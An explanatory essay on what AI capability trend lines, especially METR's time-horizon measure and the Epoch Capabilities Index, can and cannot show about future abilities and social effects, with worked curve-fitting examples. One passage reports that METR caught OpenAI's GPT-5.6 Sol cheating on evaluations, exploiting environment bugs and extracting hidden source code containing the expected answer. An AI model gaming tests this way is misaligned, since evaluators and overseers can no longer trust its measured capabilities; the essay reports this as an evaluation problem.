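# Can AI's trend lines tell us what will happen when its developers do not know?

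## The question, and the steps between a trend line and its consequences

Several organisations test artificial intelligence (AI) systems and plot the scores against the systems' release dates. On most of these charts, the points rise steeply and stay close to a smooth curve. Many people extend the curve by a year or five years, treat the height it reaches as a sign of what AI will be able to do by then, and draw conclusions about jobs, wars, scientific discovery or the survival of humanity.

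The best-known chart comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming and AI research, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled people. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in a November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the time horizon at a stricter 80% success rate grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Other tests show similar curves. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, graphed four of them in early 2026 and found rapid gains on each, with few signs of slowing until the systems neared the maximum score.

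People who work at the leading AI companies and see unpublished results do not claim to know where the trend leads. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, voiced concern that "no one is prepared for the consequences" of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. The current pace is also uncertain. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), said "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence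 had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain about it.

Outsiders can apparently predict the next score on the chart by extending the trend line, even though the people who build the systems cannot predict what will follow from it. Both can be true because the trend line tracks only scores, while the developers are mostly uncertain about what a system with a given score will be able to do, how it will behave, and what the world will do with it.

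Readers of the charts often overlook that difference. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) likens METR's chart to a Rorschach test. Optimists take it as proof that machines with most of a skilled human's abilities are coming soon, and people worried about AI safety take it as proof that catastrophe is near. Chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The chart measures neither lost jobs nor the likelihood of an AI takeover. Sydney Von Arx, of METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people are "reading too much into the graph".

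### Reading the charts

A system's capability is what it can do when tested. How people use it is a separate matter, and so are its social effects, which are the changes it brings about in employment, output, security, politics or daily life. In Mollick's essay, for example, the best AI systems score 94% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while graduate students with access to Google score about 70% inside their own field and 34% outside it. Mollick also observes that remarkably little has changed in most organisations, because companies are still very early in adopting AI. We cannot tell from either the scores or the adoption so far what the social effects will be.

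A trend line is a curve fitted to measurements of successive AI systems, plotted by release date. Extrapolation means extending that curve beyond the dates for which measurements exist. A poor fit is visible within the measured range because points lie off the curve, but analysts cannot check the extrapolated part until new systems arrive.

Many capability trends are roughly exponential, meaning the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. If the time horizon today is H₀ and it doubles every d months (the doubling time), the horizon after t months is H₀ × 2^(t/d). Suppose the best system today has a time horizon of one hour. The table compares doubling times of four months and six months with plain addition. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the pace for METR's original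 chart.

| Time from now | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 6 months | Adding 1 hour every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 16 hours | 7 hours |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 64 hours | 10 hours |

At forty hours a week, 512 hours is about thirteen weeks of work and 64 hours is less than two. Two forecasts whose doubling times differ by two months will differ by a factor of two after one year and a factor of eight after three. At the end of the first year, the six-month doubling and the plain addition give the same figure.

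On an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the four-month column would look almost flat for the first year and a half and then rise steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as long as the step from 256 to 512. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A straight line is easy to extend, but it is also easy to misjudge, because the same distance that stands for one extra hour at the bottom of the axis stands for 256 extra hours, or more than six weeks of work, near the top.

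Some measures are scored so that equal gains in points represent equal ratios. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, gives each system a single score estimated from its results on many tests. The index has risen steadily for years. According to Naam, about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the systems in METR's sample. A steady rise in the index can therefore correspond to exponential growth in the length of tasks that systems can complete.

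### The chain of inference

Anyone who argues from a chart to a claim about society makes five inferences, whether or not they spell them out:

test → score → trend line → future score → abilities → social effects

The score has to reflect the capability the tester cares about. It may not if the system saw the answers in training, the test contains errors, or the tasks have become too easy to tell the best systems apart. METR's own staff now warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure", in the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

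Next, the analyst has to choose the right kind of curve. An S-shaped curve starts out like an exponential and levels off later, so both can fit the same data equally well but give different forecasts.

Even a curve that correctly describes past progress helps with prediction only if the money, computer chips and new ideas behind it keep coming. Progress can also speed up. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. He attributes much of the acceleration visible in public data to Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Whatever the cause, extrapolating the company's earlier trend would have produced too low a forecast.

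Then someone has to translate the future score into abilities outside the test. METR's update of November 2026 shows a weakness that the time horizon alone could not have predicted. The time horizon was still growing exponentially on tasks whose success a computer can check. But when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, which takes judgment, its employees considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

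Finally, people have to use the ability, and its use has to change something. OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers, who have as much access to AI as anyone. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimates that its coding agents, AI systems that program on their own, succeeded at 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and at 46% in October. The rates differed widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, yet OpenAI concludes that people remain central to its research. These are the company's measurements of itself, and it calls the picture they give "still partial".

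Any of these inferences can fail while the others hold. The line may continue as drawn, but systems at the predicted score may still lack the ability that everyone expected. Or the ability may arrive on time and firms may not use it. Evidence for one inference therefore does little to support the next. Another year of points close to the curve is a reason to trust the curve, but not to expect hospitals or tax offices to reorganise any faster.

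A forecast that depends on several steps can be unlikely even when each step is likely. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will eliminate half of a country's bookkeeping jobs within three years. She has a good test of bookkeeping tasks and accepts its scores, which leaves four inferences. She gives each an 80% chance of being correct if the earlier ones are: she has chosen the right curve, the curve will hold for three years, systems with the predicted score will be able to close a real firm's books unaided, and firms will adopt them and cut the jobs in time. The chance that all four are correct is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, so by her own estimates the forecast is more likely to fail than come true. If she also gave the scores an 80% chance of being sound, the total would fall to 33%. With 90% at each of the four steps, it would be 66%.

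Her estimates can be multiplied because each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Someone who forgets this condition will count the same doubt more than once and get a probability that is too low. The method is also easy to abuse, since a sceptic can split any prediction into twenty steps, give each an 80% chance and conclude that the outcome is nearly impossible. This case is worth splitting into five inferences because different evidence bears on each.

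The remaining 59% covers every way the forecast could go wrong, including a curve that steepens and systems that can do the job at a lower score than she assumed, so it doesn't mean that nothing will happen. Social effects can even occur without the abilities that are supposed to cause them. In February 2026 a small financial firm, Citrini Research, published a fictional scenario in which AI destroyed several established businesses by 2028, and stock prices shifted. Days later the financial company Block announced that it would lay off 40% of its staff and implied that AI was the reason. Mollick, who recounts both episodes, thinks Block probably exaggerated the role of AI greatly. In both cases people acted on what they believed AI would do, or said they did, and their actions affected shareholders and employees.

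### Where people disagree

Much of the public argument about AI's future is over which of these inferences is weak, though the participants rarely describe it that way.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that we should expect the trend to continue until someone shows why it should end. He grants that no process grows forever, but he asks anyone who expects AI to stop short of some alarming level to explain what will stop it, or why they reject the default assumption that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

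Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also think a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they write that nobody knows which height on the graph corresponds to which ability, including the ability to kill everyone, and that developers can find out only by running the AI.

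The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect rising AI capability to take a long time to change society. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) groups AI with electricity and the internet. They stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that the many bottlenecks between capability and impact will take decades to clear.

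The commentator Richard Hanania reached a similar position in November 2026 by separating two predictions that people often treat as one. He argues that those who said AI would improve very fast have clearly been right, which makes it more puzzling that neither growth nor job losses have visibly jumped. His follow-up, *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, describes a split between people like himself, who look to market indicators, and people who listen to the industry and extrapolate the capability charts.

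Others doubt that the trend itself will last. Their usual slogan is that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that flatten out. In early 2026, a team at Wharton fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted a flattening, a forecast that Alexander cites as a mistake. Mollick leaves open the possibility that systems of the present kind will reach a limit, but he does not predict that they will.

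Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, questions the expectation that AI systems will soon improve themselves at runaway speed. In his November essay, he allows that the famous charts may be right about the benchmarks but denies that they describe real work. He calculates that, on actual tasks inside AI companies, the task length at which systems succeed 80% of the time is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

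## What the trend lines measure

Naam's figure of 16 minutes at OpenAI and METR's figure of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview are both estimates of a time horizon, in this case the task length at which AI systems succeed 80% of the time. They differ so much mainly because they are based on different tasks. A time horizon also depends on which people are timed doing the tasks and which statistical curve the analyst fits.

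### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's results up to mid-2026 are based on Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the answer.

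METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people, that is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR lacked valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

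Each AI system then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The time the AI takes doesn't matter. A system that repairs a program in five minutes has completed a two-hour task if the same repair takes a person two hours.

Next, METR fits a curve that links the length of a task to the system's chance of completing it:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

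Here p is the chance of success and t is the time people need. METR fits h and β separately to each AI system's passes and failures. When t equals h, p = 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against task length on a logarithmic axis, p follows a falling logistic curve. This curve describes a single AI system, unlike the logistic curves that some forecasters fit to progress over the years.

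Finally, METR plots h against the system's release date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in calculating h, so the method does not build in the exponential growth on the chart. They do not dispute that growth.

METR illustrates what a 50% success rate means with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, a system either passed all its attempts at a task or failed them all. Repeating one task eight times is therefore much less informative than trying eight different tasks once each.

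To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the calculation on many random samples of its tasks and attempts. On an older set of 170 tasks, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote in METR's January 2026 note *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that he could not tell whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

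### Success rates other than 50%

The same formula, solved for t, gives the task length for any success rate p:

task length = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the answer is h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4. In its announcement of the larger task set, METR (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5's 50% figure as 289 minutes on the older tasks, and the matching 80% figure was 27 minutes. So 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), which makes β about 0.58. h and β are enough to calculate the other rows of this table.

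| Success rate | 1/p − 1 | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0101 | 7 seconds |
| 95% | 0.0526 | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 0.111 | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 0.25 | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 1 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | 4 | 52 hours |

Taken literally, the table describes a system that has an even chance of completing almost five hours of programming work but is 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven seconds. Kwa says that nobody can estimate a 99% time horizon from METR's data. Detecting a 1% failure rate takes a very large sample, and he thinks METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, which is more than it has for all lengths together. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them had faults that made success impossible, no system could score above 98%, and every system's calculated 99% time horizon would be zero.

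The seven-second figure comes from the shape of the curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot match very easy tasks and very hard ones separately, and results on tasks of several hours influence its predictions for tasks of a few seconds. The 52-hour figure at the bottom of the table is just as doubtful, because even the enlarged set has no task longer than 30 hours.

AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures can raise their estimated 50% time horizon. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, an analysis that METR published in March 2026, Alexander Barry altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% time horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Without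 the easy failures, the best-fitting curve stays high for short tasks and then drops more steeply. Barry also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% time horizon of recent systems by up to 35% and raised the 80% time horizon by up to 100%.

The 27-minute figure for Claude Opus 4.5 may well be too low for the same reason. METR's calculation at the time also contained a mistake that made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered the 80% figures. METR corrected it in March 2026.

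METR gives no 99% figures. It expects the trend at high success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar. Even if METR is right about the pace, the tasks AI systems can do reliably would be much shorter than the headline task lengths. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the choice of unit

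The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which ranks AI systems without measuring how long tasks take people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Most benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, become too easy within months or years, so old and new systems have often been tested on different ones. The method links benchmarks through the systems tested on several of them, much as an exam board could compare two exams through the pupils who sat both.

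Their approach resembles item-response theory, a branch of statistics for analysing exams, in which each test-taker has an ability and each question has a difficulty. The equation is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the capability of the AI system, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A system scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers chose the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to zero. The ECI uses the same approach with different numbers on the scale.

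METR's formula has the same structure, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of h as the capability. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Ho and colleagues estimate it from the AI scores.

On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the best systems improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 points a year. The researchers also compared their capability values with METR's time horizons and found that the time horizon in minutes is approximately e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the capability value. By this conversion, a year's gain of 0.55 points multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6.

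The next table shows an imaginary series of AI systems that starts with a time horizon of one minute and gains exactly 0.55 points a year. The last column gives their scores on an imaginary benchmark with α = 4, whose difficulty they match after two years.

| Year | Capability gained, in points | Time horizon | Score on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute | 1% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 8 minutes | 10% |
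| 2 | 1.10 | 58 minutes | 50% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 7 hours | 90% |
| 4 | 2.20 | 56 hours | 99% |

The same progress is a straight line when measured in points, an exponential in minutes and an S-curve on the benchmark. Someone who looked only at the benchmark might conclude that progress had nearly stopped by the fourth year, while the time horizon alone might lead them to conclude that the fourth year brought more progress than the first three combined. People can therefore agree about what every AI system can do and still disagree about whether progress is steady or explosive.

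The right unit depends on what the forecaster wants to predict, so the data alone cannot determine it. Steady progress on the index would bring exponential growth in economic value if a system's value rose in proportion to its time horizon, but linear growth if each doubling of the time horizon added the same value.

The conversion between the scales is approximate. The capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe an AI system. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

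### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

Human time is a good unit only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and by a consistent amount. METR fitted its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for the 26 AI systems, then fitted a flexible curve to see how that difficulty changes with human time.

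Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about two minutes, so a small improvement can take a system from completing two-minute tasks to completing 30-minute ones. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

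Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on tasks they left out of the fitting. The curves predicted results better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy they used. Much of the improvement came from systems with time horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the points fell almost exactly on METR's, so METR's chart may track ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

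This matters for extrapolation because nobody knows how human time relates to AI difficulty for tasks longer than those in the set. If there were another flat stretch between a week and a month, time horizons would jump without much improvement in the systems. A steep stretch would make time horizons stall even if the systems kept improving at the same pace.

Human time predicts AI success less well for some other kinds of task. METR found only a low correlation between the two on tests of video understanding. Time horizons also differ greatly between fields. Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

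METR accepts many of its critics' points about what the chart can show. It says that an AI with an eight-hour time horizon could not automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster.

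When an AI system solves 1,000 one-hour maths problems, METR counts them as 1,000 one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because 1,000 people could have solved them separately. A typical long task, as METR uses the term, is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that nobody could have understood earlier.

Kwa defends the slope of the long-run trend more firmly than the time horizon of any particular system. If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, the whole line would be too high but equally steep. Random errors have little effect on the slope either, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But his colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that METR has no human times for most of the longer tasks, so if it consistently misjudged their length, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

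### When AI systems outgrow the test

METR needs many tasks that a system fails in order to find the point where it succeeds half the time. By early 2026 it was running out of them. The enlarged set contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR (2026) called the set "nearly saturated" in its February 2026 progress report, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

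Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, solved some of the hardest tasks. Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from five to 66 hours, as the journalist Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could have been a statistical artefact.

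A few tasks can change such an estimate a lot. When Barry left out the 15% of tasks that are public, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few AI research tasks at which it excelled. Barry attributes the drop to the small number of tasks. Systems may see public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry's alternative analyses mostly lowered the recent 50% time horizons, but the results stayed within METR's very wide confidence intervals.

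In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. METR counts a system as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours, where the upper end is more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the choice of how to score cheating would shift the system by about a year and a half of progress.

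METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems. That may be a sensible way to assess a system when the test fails, but a forecaster cannot use the assessment as new evidence for the trend, because the assessment was partly based on the trend.

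### How much independent evidence there is

Forecasters often combine results from different tests and years. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines whether the public data support this, using evidence on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Costa set out to relate capability to training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a system, but only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Developers rarely disclose the compute of closed systems, which outsiders cannot download, and METR had measured none of the 35 downloadable systems in the sample. There is therefore very little public data for forecasting time horizons from planned compute.

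Tests also change. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, the time horizon of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. This made the trend line steeper even though the AI systems were the same. Among the seven systems that Costa compared, a doubling of the time horizon on the old tasks corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new ones. Joining old and new results into a single line without adjustment may make a change in the test look like a change in the pace of AI.

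Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's collection, 52 came from METR's programme. They share tasks, scoring rules and a method of analysis, so a flaw in any of these could affect all 52. Costa does not blame METR, whose detailed records made his audit possible, and he does not think forecasting is hopeless. His own figures have limits. He selected the 62 systems partly because they suited the analysis he had planned, which probably increased METR's share, and his comparison of seven systems can reveal only large differences between test versions. Developers may also have much better unpublished data.

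### Newer measurements

Newsroom America reports that the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. In one new test, AI systems did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

METR has also developed a measure that does not depend on passing or failing. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and human workers achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Six AI models then tried to reduce it further, and their estimated expenditure horizons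 ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

In September, METR (2026) used a restricted version of the speedrun as one of five tasks to test the capability of Claude Opus 5.5. A scale in dollars is easier to relate to a research budget than one in human hours, but it also depends on an estimate of human effort. METR interviewed two leading contributors to the contest and asked an AI model for a separate estimate. Both approaches suggested about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, a figure that METR calls very uncertain.

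## Why the same data fit several curves

METR's points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but each is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, according to Thomas Kwa's note for METR. Curves that lead to very different futures can all fit points this imprecise. The main candidates, exponential, logistic and hyperbolic curves, differ in how long each doubling takes compared with the one before.

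### Three curves

The exponential curve is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the time horizon at the start and t is in months. Every doubling takes d months, without end.

The logistic curve is

h(t) = L / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/d))

L is the ceiling and m is the inflection point, when the time horizon h reaches half of L. Long before m, h doubles about every d months. Each doubling then takes longer than the last. After m, h never doubles again, because it approaches L without reaching it.

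The hyperbolic curve is

h(t) = c / (T − t)

where c is a constant and T is the date at which h becomes infinite. The time horizon doubles whenever the time left until T halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If T is 32 months away, the next doubling takes 16 months, the one after that eight, then four, then two.

Unlike most quantities, a time horizon may make sense as an infinite value, because an AI that could complete any task a person could, however long, would have no upper limit. Kwa considers this a good argument that growth will eventually become superexponential, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

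### Why the ceiling doesn't show at first

Long before its inflection point, a logistic curve almost coincides with this exponential:

E = L × 2^((t − m)/d)

The term 2^(−(t − m)/d) in the logistic formula equals L/E. Substituting it gives h = L / (1 + L/E), which is the same as E / (1 + E/L). The ratio of the two curves is therefore

h/E = 1 / (1 + E/L) = 1 − h/L

The logistic curve is 5% below the exponential when the time horizon reaches 5% of its ceiling, and 50% below when the horizon reaches half its ceiling.

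The next table compares an exponential that starts at one hour and doubles every four months with two matching logistic curves.

| Time from start | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 512 hours | Logistic, ceiling 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 8 hours | 7.9 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 20 months | 32 hours | 30 hours | 21 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 57 hours | 32 hours |
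| 3 years | 512 hours | 256 hours | 57 hours |

After a year, the curves differ by less than an hour. The lower logistic falls a factor of two behind the exponential after two years and the higher one after three, when each is halfway to its ceiling. A single reading that could be off by a factor of two can't distinguish the curves much earlier than that. So a reading of 16 hours that is still on the exponential rules out only ceilings below about 16 hours, because a logistic curve with that ceiling would have reached only eight hours by then.

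Several readings are more informative than one, but less informative than independent readings would be, because METR tests the systems on largely the same tasks. Kwa says comparisons between systems are only a bit more precise than single readings.

Some errors also push the results in one direction. METR (2026) published Alexander Barry's estimate that 80% of expert guesses at task length are within a factor of four of the true length. With errors that large, many of the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than METR thinks, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest systems. Barry's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though he can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A logistic curve that has climbed 30% of the way to its ceiling is also 30% below the exponential it first followed, so an error of this size could hide the bend completely.

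METR itself fits an exponential. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, Kwa and his colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that an exponential fitted their data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't make a ceiling less likely.

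### A forecast of flattening

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), the Wharton team whose forecast Scott Alexander criticises, did fit a logistic curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used the 15 systems that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had found that a logistic curve would not bend until far in the future, but the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

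A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. On METR's older tasks, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109. A curve with its inflection point between them, in early June, levels off at roughly 200 minutes. In December, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That system was not among the 15, and the estimate's confidence interval included 200 minutes.

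Ge and colleagues also built a more complex model. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first of the "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying base model:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow a logistic curve from 0 to 1, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants estimated from the data. For a system without reasoning, the second term is zero, so h is γ₁ × base.

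They estimated that base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. By this account, base ability was already levelling off when reasoning arrived and kept the overall curve rising. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens.

They support the idea with a theorem about products of sigmoids. Let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and multiply k such curves whose inflection points are a distance α apart, where α is at least 2:

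f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

They prove that f behaves differently in three periods:

- Until x = 0, before the first inflection point, f grows in proportion to e^(kx).
- Between the first and last inflection points, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), which still rises but at a falling percentage rate.
- After the last inflection point, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

Each component adds about one unit to the growth rate until it reaches its own inflection point, and adds little afterwards. With three components, the rate falls from about 3 to 2, then to 1, then towards zero. The product can therefore keep rising quickly long after the first component has stalled, and someone who sees only the product may mistake its growth for a single exponential.

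In the theorem, the growth rate can only fall, but growth in METR's data has been faster since 2024. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can produce this speed-up because its second factor starts at 1 and rises as reasoning improves. The theorem also takes the number of technologies as given. If researchers invent another, the last inflection point moves later. Ge and colleagues accept this. They interpret METR's forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming, and leave experts to judge whether to expect another as large as reasoning.

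### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for the simple logistic curve, 204 for the base-and-reasoning model and 340 for METR's exponential. If the unit is squared minutes, as the size of the time horizons implies, the typical errors are about 5, 14 and 18 minutes. The comparison is biased towards the logistic curve, which fits far better by this measure.

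METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon, so it minimised proportional errors. Ge and colleagues fitted their simple logistic curve to the time horizon itself, so they minimised errors in minutes. Suppose a curve predicts eight minutes for a system whose time horizon is four minutes, and 180 minutes for one whose time horizon is 160. METR's method treats the first error as larger because the prediction is double the actual value, while Ge and colleagues' method treats the second as larger because it is off by 20 minutes rather than four.

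| Actual time horizon | Predicted | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| 160 minutes | 180 minutes | 400 | 0.03 |

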